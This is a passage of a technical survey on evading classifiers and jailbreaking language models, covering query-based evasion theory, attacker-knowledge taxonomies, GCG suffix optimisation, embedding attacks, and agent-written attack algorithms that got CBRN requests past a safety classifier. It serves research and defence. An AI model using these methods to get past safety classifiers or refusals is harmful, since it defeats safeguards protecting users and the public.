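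This takes at most 2·D·L queries, where D is the number of features and L is the number of times the attacker has to narrow the range. With 1,000 features and a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 1,024, getting within 10% of the minimum takes at most 14,000 queries, because L is 7. Nelson and colleagues also found a method that needs on the order of L + √L·D queries, though for L = 7 its proven limit is no lower. They proved that in the worst case every method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L, here 1,000, so the attacker can't do enormously better than the simple method.

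The attacker learns little about the detector during the search. When one corner gets through at cost C, the attacker can drop every direction in which the detector has already blocked an input at that cost, since nothing at a lower cost in that direction will pass either. The attacker does not learn where the boundary lies in those directions, so many different classifiers would fit the same answers. Someone copying the detector would have to keep querying until the remaining candidates agreed almost everywhere, but the attacker needs only one input that would be nearly optimal for all of them. For convex sets in general, the number of queries needed to copy the boundary grows exponentially with the number of features, so evading such a detector can be easy even when copying it is infeasible. *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems by the same group, notes that linear classifiers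 are an exception, because copying them takes no more queries than evading them.

The attacker's task is harder if the allowed inputs form the convex set, as with the sphere around normal traffic. The passing input closest to the attacker's original may now lie in the middle of one of the diamond's faces, so the diamond may contain a passing input even if every corner is blocked. Nelson and colleagues used a random walk through the allowed region, sending a query at each step to check that it is still inside. The attacker estimates the centre of the region from these samples, cuts away the part on the side farther from the original input, and repeats. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in theory, but with 1,000 features D⁵ is 10¹⁵, which is more queries than any attacker will send.

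The way the attacker measures cost can make the problem much harder still. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, which a journal published in 2012, considered straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the blocked set is convex, every method then needs, in the worst case, at least

α^((D − 2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

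If distance is Euclidean, the inputs within a given distance form a ball, which has no corners, and an attacker needs exponentially many points to enclose it tightly. With 100 features, finding an input that gets past the classifier and is within 10% of the minimum distance takes more than 10³⁷ queries, and coming within a factor of two takes about 1.3 million. If distance is instead the largest change to any one feature, the number of queries needed to come within a factor of two also grows exponentially with the number of features.

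Nelson and colleagues suggest in *Classifier Evasion* that lower limits of this kind could serve as evidence that a classifier is secure. That seems optimistic, because the limits show only that every method fails on some classifier in the family, and the filter a company has trained may be one that is easy to evade.

### Scores and labels from image classifiers

All of these results assume the attacker gets one bit per query. If a linear classifier returns its score, D + 1 queries are enough to work out everything the attacker needs, as Nelson and colleagues point out. The attack on the toy filter's scores worked this way.

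By the late 2010s, most research on evasion concerned neural networks that recognise images. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) observed that the methods of Lowd and Meek and of Nelson and colleagues did not apply to these networks, which are neither linear nor convex-inducing. Researchers had no guarantees, so they counted queries in experiments. They sorted attacks by what the attacker could see. Score-based attacks use the probabilities the classifier assigns to its classes, while decision-based or label-only attacks use only the final answer.

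Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They attacked InceptionV3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. For each test photograph, they picked another class at random, and the attacker had to make the network choose it without changing any value in the image by more than 0.05.

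An attacker who sees probabilities can estimate the gradient without knowing the parameters. The attacker makes a faint pattern of random noise, adds it to the image for one query and subtracts it for another. If the probability of the wanted class is higher with the pattern added, the pattern points in a useful direction. With n patterns u₁ to uₙ, the estimate is

gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

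where P is the probability of the wanted class and σ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker moves the image a little in the estimated direction and starts again. Earlier attacks had estimated the gradient pixel by pixel, and Ilyas and colleagues put their own method at 100 to 1,000 times more efficient than attacks of that kind.

Another test gave the attacker only the top class and its probability. This attacker can't see the wanted class's probability unless that class is on top, so it starts from a picture that belongs to the wanted class. It then gradually blends in the original photograph, always keeping the wanted class on top. An attacker who sees only the label follows the same plan but has to create a score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the classifier still returns the wanted label.

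| What each query returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

Hiding every probability but the highest meant the attack needed about four times as many queries, and hiding that one too multiplied the number by another 54. Ilyas and colleagues mention an image-screening service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the median attack would cost less than $30 if the attacker saw all the probabilities and about $6,500 if they saw only the label. These figures come from one group's methods against one network, and the label-only figure is based on 100 images, compared with 1,000 for the others.

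An attacker who sees only labels needs many queries because the label rarely changes. Far from the boundary between labels, small changes to an image all produce the same label and the attacker learns almost nothing, so label-only attacks search mostly along the boundary. Brendel and colleagues start with an image that the network already misclassifies, which can be pure noise. At each step, the attacker moves the image a short way sideways, keeping the same distance from the original photograph, then slightly towards the photograph, and undoes the step if the network classifies the result correctly. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps succeed, the attacker makes them smaller. Given enough queries, this random walk ended with changes about as small as those found by attacks that could compute gradients. On one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, the median squared change was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷,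 compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for two well-known gradient attacks.

Later researchers tried to learn more from each label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimates the direction of the gradient from the labels of points around the boundary, and reports needing significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. *ADBA* (2024) drops the precise search for the boundary and compares two directions by trying both at the same distance. If only one fools the network, that direction is better. Nelson and colleagues had discarded directions in much the same way, but they could prove this was safe because the blocked set was convex.

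### What the theory takes for granted

The proofs by Lowd and Meek and by Nelson and colleagues require a classifier that doesn't change and always gives the same answer to the same input. Repeated halving becomes unreliable if answers can be wrong, because one false "blocked" sends the rest of the search to the wrong side. An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer, but Nelson and colleagues' *Classifier Evasion* leaves open whether randomised classifiers are provably harder to evade. If a filter retrains on the messages it receives, the attacker's queries also change the filter. If its owner labels all of those queries as spam, the filter may learn to stop the attack, but it may also start to block legitimate mail, as SpamBayes did.

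The attacker must also know the cost function. This is a reasonable assumption in that the costs are the attacker's own, but adding up a separate cost for each change only crudely measures how much the changes damage an advertisement, since two odd words may go unnoticed while twenty make the message unreadable. The need for starting examples is less of a problem, because an attacker who has no passing input can find one by testing inputs at rapidly increasing costs.

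Known features are a much stronger assumption. In the theory, the attacker can query any combination of feature values, but a real attacker has to send an email or a file that produces those values. Some combinations are impossible to produce, and changing one feature may change others, as Šrndić and Laskov found with PDF files. Lowd and Meek's spammer could guess thousands of the filter's features because they were English words. For other detectors, working out the features might take more effort than the search itself, and none of the query limits include that effort.

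Finally, the theory counts queries but ignores the chance that a defender will notice them. Many of the queries in these methods are slight variations on the forbidden message, so a defender can easily guess what the sender wants. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged this but set it aside because they wanted to know what the best possible attack could achieve.

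## What do the old kinds of knowledge become in a language model?

Biggio and Roli listed what an attacker may know, θ = (D, X, f, w), for classifiers that sort emails, files or pictures. All four items have counterparts in a language model. Some of these are now common knowledge, while others are harder to get than they were for a spam filter. A deployed chatbot also has parts that the list doesn't mention.

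### Training data

An attacker of PDFrate could download one of its training sets. The pre-training data of a large language model is much larger. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. Developers collect much of this text from public websites, so an attacker knows roughly what it contains without having the exact collection. Attackers can sometimes also add to it, as spammers could with SpamBayes. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their content.

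The data used to train the model to refuse requests is much smaller and usually private. An attacker who has never seen this data can still guess what it leaves out. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, explain that safety training mostly covers ordinary text in a few common languages, while the model may understand rarer languages and various encodings. A harmful request in one of those forms may not trigger a refusal. The attacker needs no data to make this guess, whereas a spammer without access to the filter needed a sample of similar mail to find out which words looked innocent.

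### Features

Šrndić and Laskov found that knowing the features helped an attacker of PDFrate most, but the attacker still had to build real files with the right feature values. This difficulty almost disappears with a language model, because the features are tokens and the attacker writes the text they come from. To control the tokens exactly, the attacker also has to know the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

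Many attacks don't need that control. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreak methods, 25 of which need only queries to the target. All but two of those 25 rewrite the whole prompt rather than choose individual tokens.

A neural network also computes its own features. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next, and researchers can find patterns in them that indicate a coming refusal. Only someone who can run the model on their own hardware, or who has been given internal access by the provider, can read the activations. The old item X therefore splits into tokens, which nearly everyone knows, and activations, which are usually available only to someone who has the weights.

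### Algorithm

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network whose design is public. The main methods of training a model to refuse are also public, at least in outline. In constitutional AI, which Villa and colleagues describe, the model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of written principles, then trains on the results. An attacker who knows the method still lacks many details, such as the exact data and the reward model (a separate model that scores replies during training).

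Some developers also publish their principles, or a usage policy that lists what their models must not help with. An attacker can learn from these documents what the training was meant to achieve, but not how well it worked.

### Parameters

Šrndić and Laskov's attacker could train a surrogate for PDFrate on about 10,000 files. Few attackers could afford to train a large language model, but anyone with suitable hardware can download one. So instead of estimating the surrogate's parameters (ŵ in the old notation) themselves, attackers now often use a model that another developer has trained.

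If the target is an open-weight model, the attacker has w exactly and can also change it. Some recent papers include such changes in their definitions of white-box access. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), for example, lists computing gradients, altering the parameters and manipulating the activations while the model runs. Computing gradients is a use of knowledge, but the other two are capabilities in the older sense, because they change the target instead of looking for an input that defeats it. NIST treats the ability to modify a model as a separate capability, "model control", and points out that some providers offer it through fine-tuning services. Customers of these services can change a model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

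### What the old list leaves out

The system prompt is part of the input, but the operator writes it and users normally don't see it. The attacker may be trying to obtain it. In *Just Ask* (2026), the attacker at first knows only that the target is a language model behind a chat API, and tries to extract the system prompt by asking questions.

A chat template is the format that marks where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the model's reply should start. Open-weight chat models generally come with their template. Behind an API, the provider's software applies the template, and the user may never see it.

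Randomness also matters more than it did with spam filters. The same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to a certain prompt 2% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker therefore learns less from a refusal than from being blocked by a filter that always gives the same answer. If the true rate of forbidden answers were 3%, the attacker would still get 100 refusals in a row about 5% of the time.

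Finally, a provider can replace the model, system prompt or safety classifier behind a product without changing the product's name, whereas a downloaded model stays the same. If the provider gives no notice, the attacker may not realise that earlier observations are out of date.

### A chain of parts

A request to a chatbot may pass through an input classifier, the template and system prompt, and then the model. The reply may pass through an output classifier before the user sees it. To get a forbidden answer, the attacker has to defeat every part that would stop it.

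*STACK* (2025), a paper on attacking such chains, describes access along two axes. The first is whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access to each component. With black-box access to a classifier, the attacker sees only "accept" or "reject", while white-box access also gives them its scores and gradients. The second is whether the attacker can run the components separately. If so, they can send text straight to the input classifier and work on it alone. Otherwise, they may not know which part blocked a request. Small differences in the output can reveal this, for example if the classifier always triggers the same refusal while the model words its refusals differently each time.

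*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes an even longer chain, with motor controllers and hardware safety filters, so an attacker may know the language model well and still not know what will stop the robot's arm.

### Current definitions

NIST wrote its definitions of white-, grey- and black-box attacks for classifiers and applies them unchanged to generative models. One of its examples of grey-box knowledge is knowing the feature representation, but this hardly distinguishes one attacker from another when the features are tokens. Its description of query access fits language models better. That access varies with how much the user can control the output, for instance by setting the temperature, and with how much information the model returns, such as logprobs or several alternative replies.

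Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, define three levels by what the attacker can observe of the target model:

- **White-box.** The attacker knows the architecture and parameters, can observe internal states and can compute gradients.
- **Black-box with logits.** Each query returns the model's scores for all possible tokens. Logits are the raw scores from which the software computes probabilities.
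- **Black-box, generation only.** Each query returns the final text and nothing else.

These levels leave out the training data, as does Carlini and colleagues' definition of white-box access. An API that returns logprobs for only the five most likely tokens would fall between the second and third levels. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether defences hold at all, so they gave attackers at every level ample computing power. They also follow the security convention that the attacker knows the system's design, so even the generation-only attacker knows far more than a stranger with an API key.

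Surveys from 2026 differ on the same points. Xu and colleagues use only two levels, white-box and black-box, and assume that neither attacker can see the training data, fine-tune the model or write the opening words of its reply. Villa and colleagues include the training data in white-box access, as NIST does, yet call this setting typical of the open-weight Llama and DeepSeek models. In their formal model, they specify whether the attacker can see the model or only query it, and leave out grey-box knowledge.

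Few papers on multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text, use the grey-box label. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) classifies 65 works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

### One label, several meanings

Papers that use "grey-box" mean different things by it. For Jain and colleagues, the attacker may know a component such as the image encoder but not how the developer aligned or deployed the model. The robotics survey's grey-box attacker knows which language model the robot uses. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025), the attacker knows the original model, how the developer fine-tuned it, the instruction template and the size of the dataset, and has similar data. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026)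 calls an attacker grey-box if they can see logprobs.

Access to logprobs alone can make an attack black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on the paper. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* calls logprobs grey-box information, while Nasr and colleagues count access to logits as black-box. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) says white-box models may expose logits and tokenisers, while black-box models offer only requests and responses.

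The labels for individual attacks vary as well. AutoDAN improves prompts with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates. Xu and colleagues call it white-box, as does *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it grey-box in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* because it uses the model's probabilities but not its parameters.

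"Black-box" is just as unclear about what an attacker may do with a surrogate. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a "strict" black-box setting in which the attacker may study the activations of an independent open-weight model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) allows prompts developed with a surrogate's gradients. Li and colleagues also call their method black-box, since it takes nothing from the target while it searches for a prompt. But it uses a surrogate's activations, and both of their surrogates are also among their five targets. When the surrogate and target are the same model, the attacker has read the target's activations.

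This matters when researchers compare attacks. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya and colleagues (2023) sorted attacks on image classifiers by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can send queries interactively, and what other data the attacker has. An earlier paper had claimed that its method was better than another attack. Suya and colleagues gave that other attack a surrogate model, and the claim no longer held. Both attacks were "black-box", but the original comparison had left out a resource that the attacker could have used.

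### Four deployments

The grid below shows what attackers would typically know at the start in four cases. In the second case, a provider serves an open-weight model behind its own safety classifier and returns only text.

| Component | Open-weight model, run locally | Open-weight model behind a provider's filter | Closed model with logprobs | Closed model, text or refusal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
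| Training data | in outline | in outline | in outline | in outline |
| Tokeniser | known | known | partly visible in the output | sometimes published |
| Architecture and training method | mostly known | mostly known | in outline | in outline |
| Weights | known | known, if the provider hasn't changed them | unknown | unknown |
| Template and system prompt | attacker chooses both | template known, system prompt unknown | mostly unknown | mostly unknown |
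| Safety classifier | none, unless the attacker adds one | unknown | unknown, if there is one | unknown, if there is one |
| Feedback | everything, including gradients | text or a block | text and logprobs | text or a refusal |
| Changes to the system | only the attacker's own | possible at any time | possible at any time | possible at any time |

One attacker clearly knows more than another only if they know at least as much on every row and more on at least one. By this test, the attacker with a local copy of the model knows more than all the others. Under NIST's general definition, this attacker is still grey-box because they lack the training data. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) suggests that guards before and after the model can reduce jailbreaks in white-box settings too. That can work where the defender runs the guards, but an attacker with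 a local copy can leave them out.

The two closed models are also easy to rank if they are otherwise alike. An attacker who receives logprobs can ignore them, and so is at least as well off as one who receives only text.

The two middle columns have no such order. An attacker of the filtered open-weight model can practise on a private copy until they have prompts that the model answers. They will then need about ten queries on average if the provider's filter lets one in ten of these prompts through, but about 10,000 if it lets through one in 10,000, unless they can learn something from the blocks. Having the model's weights does not directly improve these odds, because the filter is a different model.

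The attacker of the closed model can't practise on the target or compute its gradients, but after each query they can use the logprobs to check whether a change to the prompt made the answer they want more likely. The logprobs reveal little about any separate classifier. Which attacker has the easier task depends on whether the model or the filter is harder to get past, and perhaps neither attacker knows this at the start.

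*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) would put the filtered open-weight model in the black-box category, because it assumes that users of both commercial and open-weight models see only the text that an API returns. The API does return only text, but an attacker who recognises the model can download its weights. If the provider fine-tuned the model before serving it, the downloaded weights are only a surrogate for the served model, though probably a closer one than any spammer could have trained.

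## What does an attacker gain from having the weights?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients. Older frameworks classed such a person as the strongest attacker, and research on image classifiers seemed to support this. An image is a grid of numbers that can each change by a tiny amount, and for changes that small, the gradient predicts the effect on the classifier's score almost exactly. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, computes the gradient for the new image, and repeats. Projected gradient descent, a standard version of this attack, also moves the image back within the allowed distance ε whenever a step takes it too far.

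Against image classifiers, a simple program that used little compute broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Nasr and colleagues point out that this was unusual in computer security, where the best attacks mostly come from human ingenuity with some help from software. A researcher with the parameters could run the program and treat the result as a practical worst case, since an attacker with less information would rarely do better. Gradients don't always help, though. In the malware experiment of 2013, Biggio and colleagues got little guidance from them wherever a neural network's score was almost flat.

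### From pixels to tokens

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for these numbers, but can't adjust them freely if the attack has to be written as text. Each token has one fixed embedding, and almost all the points between embeddings match no token. The attacker therefore has to jump from one token's embedding to another's, but a gradient is only reliable for small steps.

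*ADAPT* (2026) explains how attackers get a gradient over tokens anyway, using a technique from 2018. They write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token, where that token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike a lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. For each position in the prompt, this gradient gives the attacker one number per vocabulary token. Each number estimates how swapping in that token would change the loss, which the attacker wants to minimize.

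This estimate was exact in the toy filter because the filter added up the words' weights, but it can be badly wrong in a neural network. Suppose that an embedding is a single number, e, and that the loss is (e − 2)². The current token has e = 0, so the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. Three other tokens have embeddings of 1, 2.5 and 5. Based on the gradient, switching to them would change the loss by −4, −10 and −20, so the last one looks best. Their actual losses are 1, 0.25 and 9, so the last one is worse than the current token. The attacker can avoid this mistake by using the gradient to shortlist candidates and then computing the actual loss for each.

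### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built a jailbreak on this principle and called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attacker appends an adversarial suffix, a string found by optimisation, to a harmful request. The loss is

L = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request and suffix)

where t₁ to t_H are the tokens of an opening in which the model agrees to the request and repeats what it is about. A low loss means that the model is likely to begin its reply this way.

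The attacker specifies only the opening of the model's answer because many different answers could satisfy the request, and because a model that has started to comply usually continues. A single word of agreement is too short a target, since a suffix could get the model to agree by changing the subject to something harmless.

The attacker starts with 20 arbitrary tokens and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient and, for each of the 20 positions, list the 256 tokens that it rates as most promising. This gives 5,120 possible substitutions.
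2. Choose 512 of them at random and compute the actual loss for each.
3. Make the substitution with the lowest loss.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, testing every substitution would take 640,000 evaluations per step. GCG uses 512 per step, and Zou and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, a total of 256,000 evaluations. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed about as many test emails to disguise one advertisement, but had to send them all to the target. An attacker with the weights can run every evaluation on their own hardware, where no provider can count, charge for or block them.

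Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three earlier methods on two small open-weight models of the time, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test, the attacker had to make the model output an exact harmful string. In another, the attacker optimised a separate suffix for each harmful request. For the last, the attacker optimised one suffix on 25 requests and used it on 100 new ones, which makes it a universal attack. An attack on a request succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgement. The success rates were:

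| Test | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt | PEZ | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Vicuna | 88% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact string | Llama-2 | 57% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix per request | Vicuna | 99% | 95% | 11% | 4% |
| One suffix per request | Llama-2 | 56% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Universal suffix, new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% | 3% | 6% |
| Universal suffix, new requests | Llama-2 | 84% | 35% | 1% | 0% |

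All four methods had the same access to the weights. AutoPrompt uses the same kind of gradient as GCG and had the same number of evaluations per step, but it picks one position at the start of each step and tests substitutions only there, while GCG tests them at all positions. This small difference raised the success rate on exact strings for Llama-2 from 3% with AutoPrompt to 57% with GCG. PEZ and GBDA treat the tokens as continuous during the search, much as an image attack treats pixels, and they almost always failed.

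GCG probably missed many solutions too. On Llama-2, a suffix optimised for a single request worked 56% of the time, but the universal suffix worked on 84% of requests it had not been optimised for. All the requests came from the same benchmark and all the suffixes had 20 tokens, so a working suffix of the same length must have existed for many requests where the individual search failed. Some of the suffixes also worked on closed models, whose weights the attacker did not have.

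### Better optimisers

GCG now has more than 30 successors. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 existing methods at equal amounts of computation, then describes AI agents' attempts to improve on them. The agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 4.6, could read these methods' code and results. They wrote new optimisation algorithms, tested them, and used the results to write the next version.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight safety classifier from OpenAI. The agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best existing method, I-GCG, got 47.5% of the 40 past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. The existing methods had fitted the request used for development too closely, reaching a lower loss on it than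 the new algorithms did but a higher loss on the other 40.

The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. The attacker had to make the model output a particular word. The best existing method, with its settings automatically tuned, succeeded in 82% of cases, while an algorithm written by an agent succeeded in all 50. The agent had developed this algorithm on three much smaller models, with random strings of tokens as the goal. On Meta-SecAlign, the algorithm computed new suffixes from that model's own gradients, so the researchers reused only the search method, not any attack text.

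These improvements required no new information about the targets. According to *Claudini*, most of the progress came from combining parts of existing attacks and tuning their settings. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole collection of earlier methods.

Other recent work changes how the search uses the gradient. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), the attacker replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because the attacker uses it only to find candidates and then chooses between them by their actual loss. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) attributes GCG's failures on complicated goals and heavily defended models to noise in the gradient's suggestions, and guides the search with a diffusion language model instead.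 Such a model uses the text on both sides of a gap, so it can propose tokens that make sense at any position. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) keeps GCG's search but also varies where the optimised tokens go, for instance putting them before the request instead of after it.

Even so, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient-based attacks on text unreliable in late 2025. They are also inefficient. Xu and colleagues note that attacks that choose individual tokens need more queries, and more computation per candidate, than attacks that rewrite whole prompts.

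### Puzzles with known answers

A white-box attack may fail because the model is secure or because the attack is weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), which appeared a month before GCG, presents a way to tell which.

The first tests used two existing optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, on three models. The attacker could insert up to 30 tokens into a conversation and had to make the model produce a toxic phrase. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, an old model without safety training. On Vicuna, which had been through such training, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. From these figures alone, the training might seem to have worked.

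Carlini and colleagues then built test cases that they knew to be solvable. They put many different token sequences in front of a short piece of text from Wikipedia, trying every sequence or, if there were too many, a random million, and recorded which token the model produced next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if an opening bracket comes shortly before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. The researchers chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether the optimisers could find any sequence that produced them. The continuations were harmless, but an optimiser that can't find a solution known to exist is unlikely to be a good test of safety training.

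ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Allowing the optimisers ten times as many tokens as the known solution raised the rates to 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force, which uses no gradients, had already solved every case included in the test. An attacker who knew nothing about the weights but could try about a million random sequences would have had a good chance of solving cases that both white-box optimisers mostly failed to solve.

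Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2 for these puzzles because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They expected the optimisers to do no better on models with safety training, but conjectured that stronger optimisers could jailbreak those models. GCG's results on Vicuna soon supported the conjecture. The success rates are not directly comparable, though, because the goal on Vicuna was to make the model comply with a request rather than produce a toxic phrase.

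The random-token task in *Claudini* presents a similar puzzle for newer methods. The attacker has 15 tokens to make a model output 10 randomly chosen ones, and an easy solution is to ask the model to repeat them. A person without the weights might think of this at once. Only one agent, running on GPT-5.5, came up with it, while the others kept improving the numerical search.

### Attacks that skip the tokens

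Carlini and colleagues had another reason to expect better text attacks, which came from their tests on models that also accept pictures, including one built on Vicuna. These models convert a picture into embeddings and feed them to the language model alongside the text embeddings. Starting from random images, the researchers used projected gradient descent on the pixels for up to 500 steps, and every attack made the model produce toxic text, on all the models they tried. Such inputs therefore existed, and an attacker could easily find them with gradients when the attack did not require choosing words.

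An attacker who runs the model can do without the picture and change the embeddings directly. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, froze the model's weights, placed up to 20 extra embeddings after a harmful request, and adjusted all of them at once:

new e = e − α · sign(gradient of the loss at e)

Here α is the size of the step, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change. As in GCG, the loss measured how unlikely the model was to begin its response affirmatively. The researchers didn't limit how far the embeddings could move, so the resulting embeddings usually didn't correspond to any token.

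Schwinn and colleagues optimised an attack separately for each request, and it succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, and at least 99.4% of the time on Vicuna. It took nine steps on average to get the affirmative opening, compared with GCG's 256,000 evaluations. They also optimised a universal attack on a quarter of a benchmark and tested it on the rest, where it succeeded 93.6% of the time on Llama-2.

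These rates call for some caution because the attacker could ask the model for a reply at every step of the optimisation, and one success was enough to count. On Llama-2, counting only the first step that produced the desired opening could give a rate as low as 68.5%. The test also counted a reply as harmful if it lacked certain refusal phrases, without checking whether the content was correct. However, a separate classifier found significantly more toxic language in the replies of three of the four models when they were attacked.

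The same attack also recovered information that a model was supposed to have forgotten. Another group had retrained a version of Llama-2 to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The retrained model answered 3.6% of a set of questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original. With the best embedding attack, the retrained model answered 30.9% correctly.

Only someone who runs the model can use an embedding attack, since an ordinary API accepts text and converts it into embeddings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that models have different embedding spaces, so an attack found on one cannot be transferred directly to another. This limit hardly matters to an attacker who wants harmful output and already has a capable open-weight model. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a newer version that alters the embeddings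 of the request's own tokens instead of adding new ones, which leaves the visible prompt unchanged.

### Is white-box access the worst case?

A white-box attacker can ignore the weights and do anything a black-box attacker can, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible black-box one. But a test only shows how well a particular algorithm did with a particular amount of computing power. Finding a jailbreak proves that the model is vulnerable, but if the test finds none, another search still might.

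Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that any test that only varies the input gives a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. Nobody can check every input, because there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The researchers trained models to forget hazardous biology, then tried to bring the knowledge back with five input attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt. The model with the best balance of forgetting and general ability answered 26% of the biology questions correctly before the attacks and 28% after the most successful one.

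Holding the weights also lets an attacker retrain the model, which is more a capability than a kind of knowledge. The best attack that changed the same model's weights or activations raised its score to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still recoverable, although this does not prove that any text input could have recovered it.

Text attacks can't succeed more often than the best possible embedding attacks of the same length, because every text is also a sequence of embeddings. For models on which embedding attacks succeed almost every time, this upper limit is close to 100%, so we learn little from it about what an attacker restricted to text can do. Tests on current models therefore leave open the possibility that many more text attacks exist than text optimisers have found.

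A spammer who could add any word equally easily needed little more than the filter's weights to work out which words to add. An attacker who downloads a language model's weights also has all the information needed, but has no comparable algorithm for finding the right text. A defence that withstands today's white-box optimisers could therefore still fail against a better optimiser, or against someone without the weights who finds the right prompt.

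## What does an API reveal with each answer?

GCG needs the weights only to shortlist substitutions. It then picks the one with the lowest loss, which depends on the probabilities the model assigns to certain tokens. If an API returns those probabilities, an attacker without the weights can still do this second step by sending queries.

### Five kinds of feedback

The table ranks what a query may return, starting with the most informative.

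| Feedback | What it tells an attacker who wants a particular reply |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of all possible next tokens | How likely the model is to begin that way, even if the chance is tiny |
| Logprobs of the top few tokens | The same, but only if the wanted token is among them |
| Sampled text | Whether the model gave the reply this time, and what it wrote instead |
| A refusal | That this attempt failed, and perhaps which part of the system stopped it |
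| Flagged or not flagged | Whether a classifier objected |

An attacker who has one kind of feedback can usually derive the kinds below it. With all the probabilities, for example, they can pick out the highest, draw a sample, and check whether it is a refusal. The last row is partly an exception, because the bit often comes from a separate safety classifier.

The largest gap is between logprobs and text. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply with the word the attacker wants. The attacker changes one token of a suffix, and the chance triples to 3 in 10,000. The word's logprob rises from −9.21 to −8.11, so a single query shows that the change helped. Eight triplings in total would bring the chance to 66%.

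An attacker who sees only text gets a refusal before the change and almost certainly another after it. With 10,000 samples per suffix, they could expect one success with the old suffix and three with the new one, too few to tell reliably which suffix is better. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the first seven improvements might not change the reply at all. Label-only attacks on image classifiers needed so many queries because small improvements often left the label unchanged too.

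### Following the probability of one word

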